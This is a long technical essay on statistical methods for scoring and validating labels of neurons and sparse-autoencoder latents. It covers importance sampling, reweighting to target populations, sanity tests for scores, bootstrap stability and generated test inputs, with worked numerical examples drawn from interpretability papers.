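A few huge weights can ruin an estimate. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. This happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. Owen made long projects more common by multiplying every task's average length by four, then weighted the results back. These 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the project's length worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was only about 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling. Kish's effective sample size is therefore useful for detecting extreme weights, but it is a poor guide to precision when we deliberately oversample the inputs that matter.

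One way to limit the weights is to draw part of the sample from the original population. If a tenth of the draws come from there, no input can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a simple random sample. Owen calls this a defensive mixture.

Another option is to cap the largest weights. Oh and colleagues describe this as accepting a small bias for a more stable estimate, but the bias can be large. In the example, capping the silent inputs' weight at 1,000 would give a sensitivity of 9,000/11,000, or 0.82, and undo most of the correction.

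### Choosing which images people check

Dividing the 200 checks differently would not help much in the example, because so few silent inputs have the concept. The researcher needs a way to find those inputs without checking every input.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to score labels for neurons in two image classifiers. Each score would be the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence across all 50,000 images in a standard test collection. Computing the activations was easy, but paying three people to check every image would have cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would have cost less, but it might have contained no images of the concept.

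They used importance sampling, the technique that Wu and Hilton applied to rare outputs. Let āᵢ be the neuron's activation on image i after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and let c̄ᵢ be the concept value treated the same way. The correlation is the average of āᵢ × c̄ᵢ, so the most useful images are those for which this product is far from zero. The team didn't know c̄ᵢ before asking people, so they substituted a rough guess, ĉᵢ, from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The chance of drawing an image was

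q(xᵢ) ∝ |āᵢ × ĉᵢ + 0.001|.

The sampling favours images that strongly activate the neuron and probably show the concept. The team added the small constant so that other images could be sampled too.

They corrected for the uneven draw by weighting each input by the usual ratio p/q, where p is 1/50,000 and q is the probability of drawing that input. They applied the weights first to the mean of the concept values, then to their standard deviation, and finally to the correlation.

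The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach similar accuracy, both in simulations and in a trial with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The trial covered only five neurons, with clear concepts such as "lizard", so the reduction could be smaller for vaguer concepts. Sampling by squared activation, which doesn't require guessing the concept, also beat uniform sampling, though by less.

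The corrected estimate can be unstable if the guesses about which inputs have the concept miss some of them. Suppose that, in the invented corpus, a model that needs little compute flags 30,000 of the silent inputs as likely to have the concept. The researcher checks 50 flagged inputs and 50 of the other 960,000, and finds the concept in 30 of the flagged inputs and none of the others. The estimated sensitivity is then 9,000/(9,000 + 18,000), or 0.33. But each unflagged input checked has a weight of 19,200, so finding the concept in just one of them would lower the estimate to 0.19.

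The workers in the trial gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images showed a lizard, one worker checking them all would correctly label about 44 as lizards and wrongly label about 6,500 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the answers with Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability that the image has the concept and updates it with each answer. With a 13% error rate, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. If the prior is 1% and two workers say yes, the odds go from 1:99 to about 45:99, a probability of 31%. A majority vote would record the concept as certainly present. If the prior is 50%, the same two answers give 98%. Using SigLIP's guess as the prior worked best, and saved a further factor of about five over the other ways of combining answers. (The calculation assumes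 that workers make errors independently, which may fail for images that confuse everyone.)

With both methods, the team evaluated 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels for $720, using 90 images and two workers per image. They estimated that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without these methods. A revised version, *Beyond Top Activations*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. According to Papernotes, a website that summarises papers, the methods in that version together cut the cost by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

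SigLIP's influence on the results is a reason for some caution, because the highest-scoring labelling method also used SigLIP to choose its labels. When the team replaced the SigLIP prior with a fixed 1%, this method still came first, but its average correlation in one of the networks fell from 0.24 to 0.15.

### Reweighting to a different population

Weights can also adjust a probe set to represent a population it was not drawn from. The simplest method is post-stratification. After drawing the inputs, the researcher sorts them into groups, for example by corpus or topic, and weights each group to match its share of the target population.

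Suppose that a probe set is mostly Wikipedia, but the claim is about the users of a chatbot:

| Source | Share of probe set | Share of user traffic | Weight | Firing rate | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-like text | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Conversation | 15% | 60% | 4 | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| Code | 5% | 30% | 6 | 1% | 0.20 |

The unit fires 1,450 times per million inputs in the probe set, and 965 of those firings match the label, a match rate of 0.67. On user traffic, it would fire 3,700 times per million inputs, with 1,115 matches, a rate of 0.30. Code accounts for most of the change because the unit fires on it often.

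The researcher should weight the inputs and then compute the match rate from the weighted counts. The match rate is a share of firings, so a source that causes more firings must count for more. Averaging the three match rates by each source's share of traffic instead gives 0.58, which is far too high.

Post-stratification is a special case of weighting by density ratios. If inputs with description x have probability p(x) in the target population and q(x) in the probe set, each gets the weight p(x)/q(x). This corrects for covariate shift, where the probe set and the population differ in how common each x is, but the unit's behaviour for a given x is the same in both.

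A researcher can estimate density ratios by training a classifier to distinguish probe inputs from inputs drawn from the target population. With equal numbers from each set, a probe input that the classifier assigns to the target population with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the probability is 0.999, the weight is 999. A classifier that separates the sets almost perfectly will therefore give most probe inputs almost no weight and a few enormous weights. This would probably happen with a classifier trained on BERT's activations for the corpora that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, since those activations were enough to identify the corpus with high accuracy.

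### Overlap and sameness of behaviour

Reweighting works only under two conditions. Every part of the target population must have had some chance of entering the probe set (overlap). Within each group, the unit and the concept must also behave the same way in the probe set as in the target population.

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that the probe set must include inputs from every group in the population. If the probe set above had contained no code, its match rate would have been 0.91. Reweighting Wikipedia and conversation to their proportions in user traffic would lower this to 0.74, but the true value is 0.30. Because the adjustment moves the estimate in the right direction, it can make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The weight for code would be its 30% share of traffic divided by its share of the probe set, which is zero, and no choice of weights for the other groups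 can supply its match rate. This is coverage error, and correcting it requires new inputs.

The condition about behaviour can fail even when every group is present. Code from a public repository is usually complete and tidy, while users often paste broken fragments and error messages. If the unit fires on error messages, giving the repository code more weight won't reveal that. The earlier calculation for Arabic script relied on the same condition, because it assumed the latent would fire on the same fraction of Arabic tokens however common they were.

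*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models that stand in for consumers in market research. A simulated panel may contain too many young city dwellers, or it may overstate how much they want to buy a product. Reweighting can correct the first error but leaves the second unchanged.

Grouping inputs by a sensible variable may explain only part of the difference between a sample and its population. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, including one that edits a step and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, the model passed this test 7.4 percentage points more often among the problems it had originally answered correctly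 than among all of them. Differences between problems with different numbers of editable operations, a rough indicator of difficulty, accounted for only 42.8% of the gap. The rest arose among problems with the same number of editable operations, so weighting by that number can't be relied on to remove it.

For a unit in a fixed network, the second condition holds automatically if x is the complete input, because the network gives the same activation whenever it processes the same text. But then overlap is nearly impossible, since two corpora share very few long passages. Coarser descriptions such as "code" or "about sport" make overlap easier, but make it less plausible that the unit behaves the same way in both populations. The researcher has to find groups broad enough to occur in both populations and narrow enough for the unit to behave alike within them.

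Weighting by density ratios for whole passages can require impractically many passages, even when every passage is possible in both populations. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that reweighting generally needs a sample of about eᴰ inputs, where D is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the target population. If each token adds 0.2 to D, a 128-token passage has D = 25.6, and the researcher would need about 130 billion passages. Weights based on a few topics are less exact in principle but far more practical.

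### Combining weights with predictions

A researcher who can't fully trust the weights can combine them with a model that predicts the concept. The doubly robust estimate of how many inputs have the concept is

Σ m(xᵢ) over the population + Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ − m(xᵢ)) over the sample.

Here m(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for input i, cᵢ is the answer from a human check, and wᵢ is the weight. The first sum adds up the predictions, and the second uses the checked inputs to estimate how far off they are. The estimate works if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of input, their errors cancel out even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the second sum corrects the predictions, however inaccurate they are.

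In the invented corpus, suppose a model predicts that 20,000 of the 990,000 silent inputs have the concept. If its predictions match the human checks on all 100 sampled silent inputs, the estimate stays at 20,000 and the sensitivity is 0.31. If it missed the concept in one of them, the estimate rises by 9,900 and the sensitivity falls to 0.23. Each error still has a large weight, but an accurate model makes few errors, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample than one based on the human checks alone.

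When the researcher draws the probe set with known probabilities, the weights are right by design and the model can only affect precision. The double protection matters more when nobody knows how the inputs got into the sample. Ferreira and Goyeneche used this protection for Uruguay's census. They estimated the chance of a response in each small area from the number of online questionnaires the office could link to a dwelling, then adjusted the weights to reproduce known totals by age, sex and region.

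The method still fails if both models are wrong. In simulations by Tigre and Souto, the bias stayed below 0.03 when either the weights or the predictions were right. When people's decision to respond depended on the answers they withheld, the bias was about 0.23, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Even in some of the low-bias cases, the intervals contained it only 88% to 94% of the time.

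No published study appears to have used a doubly robust estimate to evaluate a unit's label. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) uses one to estimate how a particular property of a passage affects readers' responses. Oikarinen and colleagues combined SigLIP's guesses with human answers, but their Bayesian method does not estimate and subtract SigLIP's errors.

The closest work on the inside of a network relies only on weighting the inputs. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, asked which parts of two language models were responsible for toxic text. They studied blocks of neurons, about one per layer. Some topics attract more toxic language than others, so a block that merely responds to politics could look responsible for toxicity. They grouped the prompts into three topics and weighted the prompts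 to remove the association between topic and prompt. After this adjustment, responsibility appeared spread across more blocks, especially in the model Bloomz.

Overlap was a problem here too, because a prompt determines the activations it produces. The same activations therefore almost never occur with a different prompt, and the weights can become extreme. Fotouhi and colleagues reduced the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each, used a method that discourages very unequal weights, and limited the most extreme 5% of values at each end. They did not switch off the blocks they had identified to check whether toxicity fell, a more direct test that they left for future work.

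## Scoring a label and measuring its stability

Weighting makes a score correct for the target population, but the researcher still has to choose which score to use. For the pet neuron, which labels looked good depended on whether they were scored by match rate, sensitivity or IoU. Some other scores barely change even when a label is clearly wrong. Every score also has a margin of error, because a different draw of inputs would have given a different number and perhaps a different label.

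### Two sanity tests

In the paper that introduced the pet neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 scores, including most of those in use. If a label fits a unit well, they reasoned, damaging the label should lower its score. They damage it in two ways:

- The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s in the concept vector to 0. The label becomes too narrow, like "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats.
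- The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the concept is twice as common. The label becomes too broad, like "animals" for a unit that fires only on dogs.

A score passes if both kinds of damage lower it by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The team ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that fire exactly when the concept is present.

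Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs have a concept and a unit fires on exactly those 100. Every score in the table below then starts at 1. The second and third columns give the score after each kind of damage, and the last two give the share of real units whose score fell.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Real units, deleted | Real units, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
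| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 | 24% | 70% |
| Area under the curve | 0.997 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.51 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% |

Only the last five passed. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the match rate and sensitivity, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises how the match rate and sensitivity trade off as the threshold moves.)

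The match rate fails because it depends only on the inputs that make the unit fire. Extra labels can turn mismatches among those inputs into matches, but never the reverse, so the score cannot fall. It remains popular partly because nobody has to check the silent inputs. Sensitivity fails when labels are removed rather than added. Random deletion removes about the same share of labels from firing and silent inputs, so sensitivity is as likely to rise as to fall.

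Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, fails both tests. When a concept is rare, nearly all the agreement comes from inputs that lack the concept and don't activate the unit. If the unit fires on fewer than half of the inputs with the concept, randomly deleting concept labels can even raise accuracy, because it removes more disagreements than it creates.

Errors in real labels aren't random, so the team repeated the tests on an image classifier, using narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five scores passed. Cosine similarity, one of the five, has a serious flaw because it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation of some units almost destroyed the score's ability to pick out the right labels, even though later layers could easily compensate for the change.

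The team also measured how reliably each score ranked right labels above wrong ones, using units whose concepts they already knew, mostly from the final layers of classifiers. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, and the match rate scored only 0.67. This ranking is less certain than the results of the sanity tests because units in hidden layers may behave differently.

### What top-and-random examples do to a good score

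Correlation passes both tests on a random sample but fails the extra labels test on the mixture of top-activating and random excerpts that OpenAI used. In the comparison with known concepts, that mixture lowered correlation's result from 0.88 to 0.66.

This is because the mixture contains few inputs that could show that a label is too broad. The team's version had 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled as containing it puts a false label on about 1% of the rest. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one falsely labelled input is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In the team's simulations, doubling the labels lowered the score in only 22.6% of trials. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why OpenAI's best-scoring labels did so much worse when Huang and colleagues checked them.

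Weighting the examples using their inclusion probabilities removes the bias. But weighting can't add false positives to a sample that has none, so a corrected score based on 25 random inputs would be right on average but still miss the problem in most samples.

Test examples can also give away the answers. OpenAI's method and the much cheaper tests in Delphi dominate current practice, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Chen (2026) examined examples from both in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Delphi's fuzzing test shows a language model a label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and asks whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia stores the results of such tests for many latents. It had cut most of the firing excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91% of them that activation was on the ninth token.

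Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 1,001 stored tests covering 500 latents, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and on silent examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which did read the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in silent excerpts were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would not be statistically significant. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969.

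OpenAI's files have a similar weakness, because they list each neuron's top-activating excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. (Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which flatters it somewhat.)

The language models probably weren't using these shortcuts. In the few stored examples where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that never reads the label can get 0.98. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, along with the score for shuffled labels, where each unit gets another's label. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations with the right labels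 and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that predicted the same position for every latent scored 0.015. These results are much better evidence that the labels contain information about the units.

### Scores change with the frequency of the concept

Like the match rate of the Arabic latent, even a sound score depends on how common the concept is in the probe set. Suppose that a unit fires on 80% of inputs with a concept and on 1% of all others. If a share g of the inputs has the concept,

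match rate = 0.8g / (0.8g + 0.01(1 − g)).

As the concept becomes rarer, the true matches dwindle and the false ones hardly change:

| Inputs with the concept | Match rate | IoU | F1 | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.971 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.988 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.990 |

The unit responds to each kind of input in the same way in all three rows. A researcher using the first probe set would call it a good detector of the concept, while a researcher using the last would find that 93% of its firings were on inputs without the concept. Each would be right about their own probe set. Accuracy rises as the other scores fall, and on the last probe set a unit that never fired would have an even higher accuracy, 0.999.

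Sensitivity stays at 0.80 throughout, and the area under the curve (treating the unit as simply on or off) stays at 0.895. These scores depend on rates within the two groups of inputs, so the sizes of the groups don't affect them. They also fail the missing labels test, because when a concept is rare, the inputs that lose their labels are then counted in a group so large that they barely change its average.

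A researcher can avoid this choice by publishing the two rates, here 80% and 1%. Readers can then use them with the concept's frequency in their own population to calculate any score in the table, as long as the unit behaves the same way within each group there. Without the rates, a difference between scores from two corpora is hard to interpret. A fall in IoU from 0.73 to 0.40 could mean that the label describes the unit less well in the second corpus, or only that the concept is rarer there. Comparing units has the same problem, since a unit for a rare concept tends to score lower than an equally selective unit for a common one.

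### How far a score can be from the truth

A labelling method usually scores many candidate labels and keeps the best. That label's score is likely to be too high, because it was chosen partly for happening to suit this sample. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng worked out how large the error can be.

For one label chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in its accuracy. To cover m candidates at once, they divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured accuracy on n inputs is then within

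r = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, ln(2m/δ) is ln 40,000, or about 10.6, and r is 0.023. The number of candidates matters surprisingly little. A million candidates would raise r only to 0.030.

Other scores use only some of the inputs. The next table gives their margins for the same 10,000 inputs if the unit fires on 5% of them and the concept occurs in 0.1%.

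| Score | Inputs that determine the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All 10,000 | ±0.023 |
| Match rate | 500 that make the unit fire | ±0.10 |
| IoU | About 500 that have the concept or make the unit fire | ±0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 10 that have the concept | ±0.73 |
| Area under the curve | 10 that have the concept, compared with the rest | ±0.73 |

The last two margins are useless for scores that lie between 0 and 1. For the area under the curve, the formula for r has an extra factor of g(1 − g) in the denominator under the square root, where g is the concept's frequency. A researcher would need about 2.1 million inputs to reduce the margin for this area to 0.05, or fewer if they deliberately collected inputs that contain the concept.

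The best-scoring candidate can differ from the truly best one by up to twice the margin, which is 0.046 for accuracy. Accuracy had the smallest errors in the simulations that Yan and colleagues ran with binary labels. But it fails both sanity tests, and its small margin is of little use. If a unit fires on 1% of inputs, a perfect label has an accuracy of 1 and a label that applies to nothing has 0.99. This difference is smaller than 0.046, so the guarantee would allow a method to choose the empty label.

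In one of their simulations, the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, and the unit fires on 5% of inputs, including 90% of those that contain the concept. The label's accuracy is 0.95, although only 1.8% of the inputs that activate the unit contain the concept. A small sample is enough to estimate that accuracy precisely, but the estimate is almost no help in judging whether the label is good. It is better to choose a score that passes the sanity tests and then collect enough inputs to estimate it.

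### Resampling the probe set

A margin of error for the score doesn't show whether the same label would win again. To find out, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw a new probe set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
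2. Run the labelling method on it and record the winning label.
3. Repeat 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The researcher reports the whole set instead of a single label. On three image classifiers, the team applied this to NetDissect and to CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model trained on images and captions to judge which concepts an image contains. They reported how often the most frequent label won, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs:

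| Network | NetDissect: top label's share | NetDissect: labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: top label's share | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

A single label from NetDissect is therefore fairly stable in one of these networks and close to arbitrary in another. Some of the instability may be harmless, because a neuron's label can switch between related concepts such as "python" and "reptiles". Resampling adds a modest amount of computation, because the network has to process each image only once. In one test, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

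The bootstrap is good at exposing labels that rely on a few unusual inputs. Each input is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so a label that depends on one strange sentence will often disappear. When the inputs are tokens, the researcher should resample whole documents, or the label will look too stable.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured stability more directly, by drawing different examples from the same corpus. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and calculating the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every latent keeps its own score. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. Their own results show how demanding this is:

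| What changed | Predicting activations, Pythia | Predicting activations, Apertus | Choosing passages, Pythia | Choosing passages, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label's wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The examples, within one corpus | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With either score, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Researchers often pick a few high-scoring latents for closer study, and these results suggest that another draw would have given them different ones. A low intraclass correlation means that the scores can't be used to rank the latents, but it doesn't prove that every score is wildly wrong, because the latents may differ little in quality.

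### Does the set contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee that the bootstrap set contains the right label. They assume the right label is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other candidate's by some amount Δ. If Δ is at least twice the margin r, a single run will probably find the right label. Let p be the chance that a run returns a wrong label. The theorem combines the 100 runs using the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in independent trials.

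The main text and the last line of the proof in the appendix give different formulas for the guaranteed coverage. With 100 runs, 95 of them in the set, the main text's formula gives the chance of at most four errors. The proof's last line swaps p and 1 − p, so it gives the chance of at most four correct runs. For p = 0.05, the first formula gives 44% and the second practically zero.

The reasoning leads to a third formula instead. If the right label is missing from the set, at least 95 runs must have returned a different label. The coverage is therefore at least the probability of 94 or fewer errors, which is almost exactly 1 for independent runs with p = 0.05.

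But the runs are not independent in the way the theorem requires, because they all resample the same probe set. Suppose that one in ten probe sets is so unrepresentative that every resample gives the wrong label, and that the other nine always give the right one. Any single run then has a 10% chance of error. If 100 runs were independent, the chance of 95 or more errors would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. Here it is 10%, because an unrepresentative probe set makes all 100 runs wrong.

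A weaker guarantee still holds, because the average number of errors in 100 runs is 100p whether or not the runs are related. If 95 or more errors occur with probability P, the average is at least 95P, so P is at most 100p/95. With p = 0.05, the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 94.7%. This guarantee is no better than that of a single run, and adding more runs doesn't improve it.

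Even this depends on knowing p, and the published formula for p applies to a fresh sample from the population. A resample has two sources of sampling error, the drawing of the original probe set and the resampling itself. Each adds a variance of about σ²/n to an average, so the total variance is about twice that of a fresh sample. The formula is also useful only when the best label leads by a large enough margin. For accuracy, with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates, a lead of 0.046 gives p = 0.05, but a lead of 0.03 gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. The scores of closely related labels will often differ by less than that, and a polysemantic unit may have no single right label.

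The bootstrap sets are still useful for describing how much a label depends on the particular inputs drawn, but they aren't guaranteed to contain the correct label with the stated probability.

### Testing the label on a different source

Both the margins of error and the bootstrap assume that the probe set is a random sample from the target population. If it comes from a narrower frame, their results apply only to that frame. Resampling the Quora questions would probably keep producing "song titles" for neuron 221, because every resample consists of Quora questions. Resampling the Wikipedia passages could just as consistently produce "historical events". Each label would look stable, and resampling one dataset would not show that the other gives a different label.

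A better score wouldn't show whether a label holds on another corpus. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the illusion in BERT arose partly because Bolukbasi and colleagues read only top-activating sentences, which amounts to scoring labels by match rate. They are probably right that a score such as correlation would have exposed labels that fit only the strongest activations within a corpus. But a label could have a high correlation across all the Quora questions and still fail on Wikipedia.

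To find out whether a label holds beyond the corpus it came from, the researcher has to test the same label on inputs from a different source. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new label for each corpus, which shows whether the labelling process is reliable but not whether a label from one corpus still applies in the other. The firing threshold should stay fixed too. If the researcher counts the top 5% of activations in each corpus as firing, the unit will fire equally often in both by definition, even if it barely activates in one.

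Consider again the unit that fires on 80% of inputs with the concept and 1% of inputs without it. Suppose a researcher labeled it using a corpus where 10% of inputs contain the concept. Its match rate there is 0.90. In a second corpus, where 1% of inputs contain the concept, the match rate should fall to 0.45 if the unit behaves the same way. If the researcher finds 0.45, the label still fits the unit as well as before, and the fall is due entirely to the concept being less frequent. If the sensitivity is still 0.80 but the match rate is 0.10, the unit must be firing on about 7% of inputs without the concept, seven times as often as before. Something the label doesn't cover is activating the unit in the second corpus, and the researcher can find out what it is by reading a random sample of those firings.

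## Generating inputs that the corpus does not contain

A label can pass tests on several corpora and still be wrong about inputs that none of them contain. Researchers can generate these inputs instead of searching for them.

### Optimising an input

Activation maximisation starts from an arbitrary input, usually an image of random noise, and changes it in small steps that raise the unit's activation. At each step, the computer works out how much the activation f(x) would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient, ∇f(x), and the next image is

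x + η∇f(x),

where η is a small step size. After many steps the image often shows something recognisable, such as feathers or an eye. Researchers call it a feature visualisation. The method needs no corpus, so it can reach inputs that nobody has photographed.

Images optimised only to maximise a unit's activation f(x) tend to look like noise. Researchers therefore maximise f(x) − λR(x) instead, where R(x) penalises unnatural-looking images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the images easier to interpret, but it also influences what they show. A single search also finds only one local maximum. For a unit that responds to buses and tents, every search might produce a bus unless the researcher rewards differences between the images.

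Text is harder to optimise because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A program can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but it still has to test them, and it often ends with a string of tokens that nobody would write.

### Changing one property at a time

A high activation does not show which part of the input caused it. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* A researcher can find out by covering the eyes with a plain patch and measuring how far the activation falls. With text, the researcher can swap "dog" for "wolf" and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

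Neuroscientists use the same design. They generate images with many of the statistical regularities of natural textures, then scramble each one into noise that keeps its average orientations and spatial frequencies. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* reports that neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond equally to both kinds of image on average, while neurons in the next area, V2, respond more strongly to the textures. V2 neurons must therefore be sensitive to something that the scrambling destroys.

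A single comparison shows a property's effect in only one context. The Gemma latent that fired on "soundness" after "Despite" would seem not to respond to "soundness" in any pair of sentences without "Despite". The researcher therefore has to repeat the change in many contexts, and still has to guess which property to change.

### Writing inputs from a label

A researcher can also give a language model a unit's label, ask it for texts that fit, and count how many make the unit fire. This estimates sensitivity only for the texts that this model writes from that label. Like any test of sensitivity, it can reveal labels that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow.

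*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses generated texts to train a model that labels latents. The model proposes several labels for a latent, and a second model writes texts from each. The first model is then trained to imitate the label whose text produces the highest activation. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's label was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it produced no activation. The trained model's label named the programming language Dart and some of its components. A text written from that label reached an activation of 136, above the latent's recorded maximum of 81.

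Because only the best text counts, a label can earn a high reward even if most of its texts fail, and leaving out a latent's other meanings does not lower the reward. The training therefore favours labels that describe the strongest activations, much as reading top-activating examples does.

### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the results of each test to design the next one. Their system, which uses GPT-5 in several roles, reads ten top-activating examples from Neuronpedia, proposes four hypotheses about the latent, and writes a test text for each. It then measures the latent's activation on that text and accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another text. The final label combines the accepted hypotheses, so it can include several meanings.

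The inputs that fail to activate a latent are often the most informative. Neuronpedia labeled one latent in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". It also tried "He turned the lock on the door" on a Gemma latent that fires on locks in computer code, and the latent did not activate. Top-activating examples could not have established either limit, because they include only inputs that activate the latent.

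Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's in four layers of each of three language models. They asked a model to write sentences from each label and measured the share that reached at least half the latent's highest known activation. Averaged over the twelve layers, this share was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for Han and colleagues' labels. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out examples improved less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on the test that most resembles their system's own procedure, and a label that names an exact word makes it easy to write a sentence that reaches the threshold. The comparison also covers only ten latents per layer.

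An agent can test anything it thinks of, but its ideas start from ten top-activating examples. If these all show one meaning of a latent, nothing in the procedure ensures that the agent will look for another.

### Similar texts that leave a latent silent

When a text written from a label fails to activate a latent, either the label is wrong or the latent misses inputs it should detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts on which a latent fired, with the firing tokens marked, and asked for new texts that shared what the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the share of ten new texts on which it fired.

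In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these latents, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So a label can predict a latent's activations well on ordinary excerpts even when the latent fails to activate on at least half of the texts that seem to fit.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate for a single latent. A latent that fires on 70% of such texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the latents that scored 0.2 or below.

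The language model might also have written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's real firing excerpts, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this latent, which stayed silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the excerpts |
| Real excerpts on which the latent fired | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
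| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

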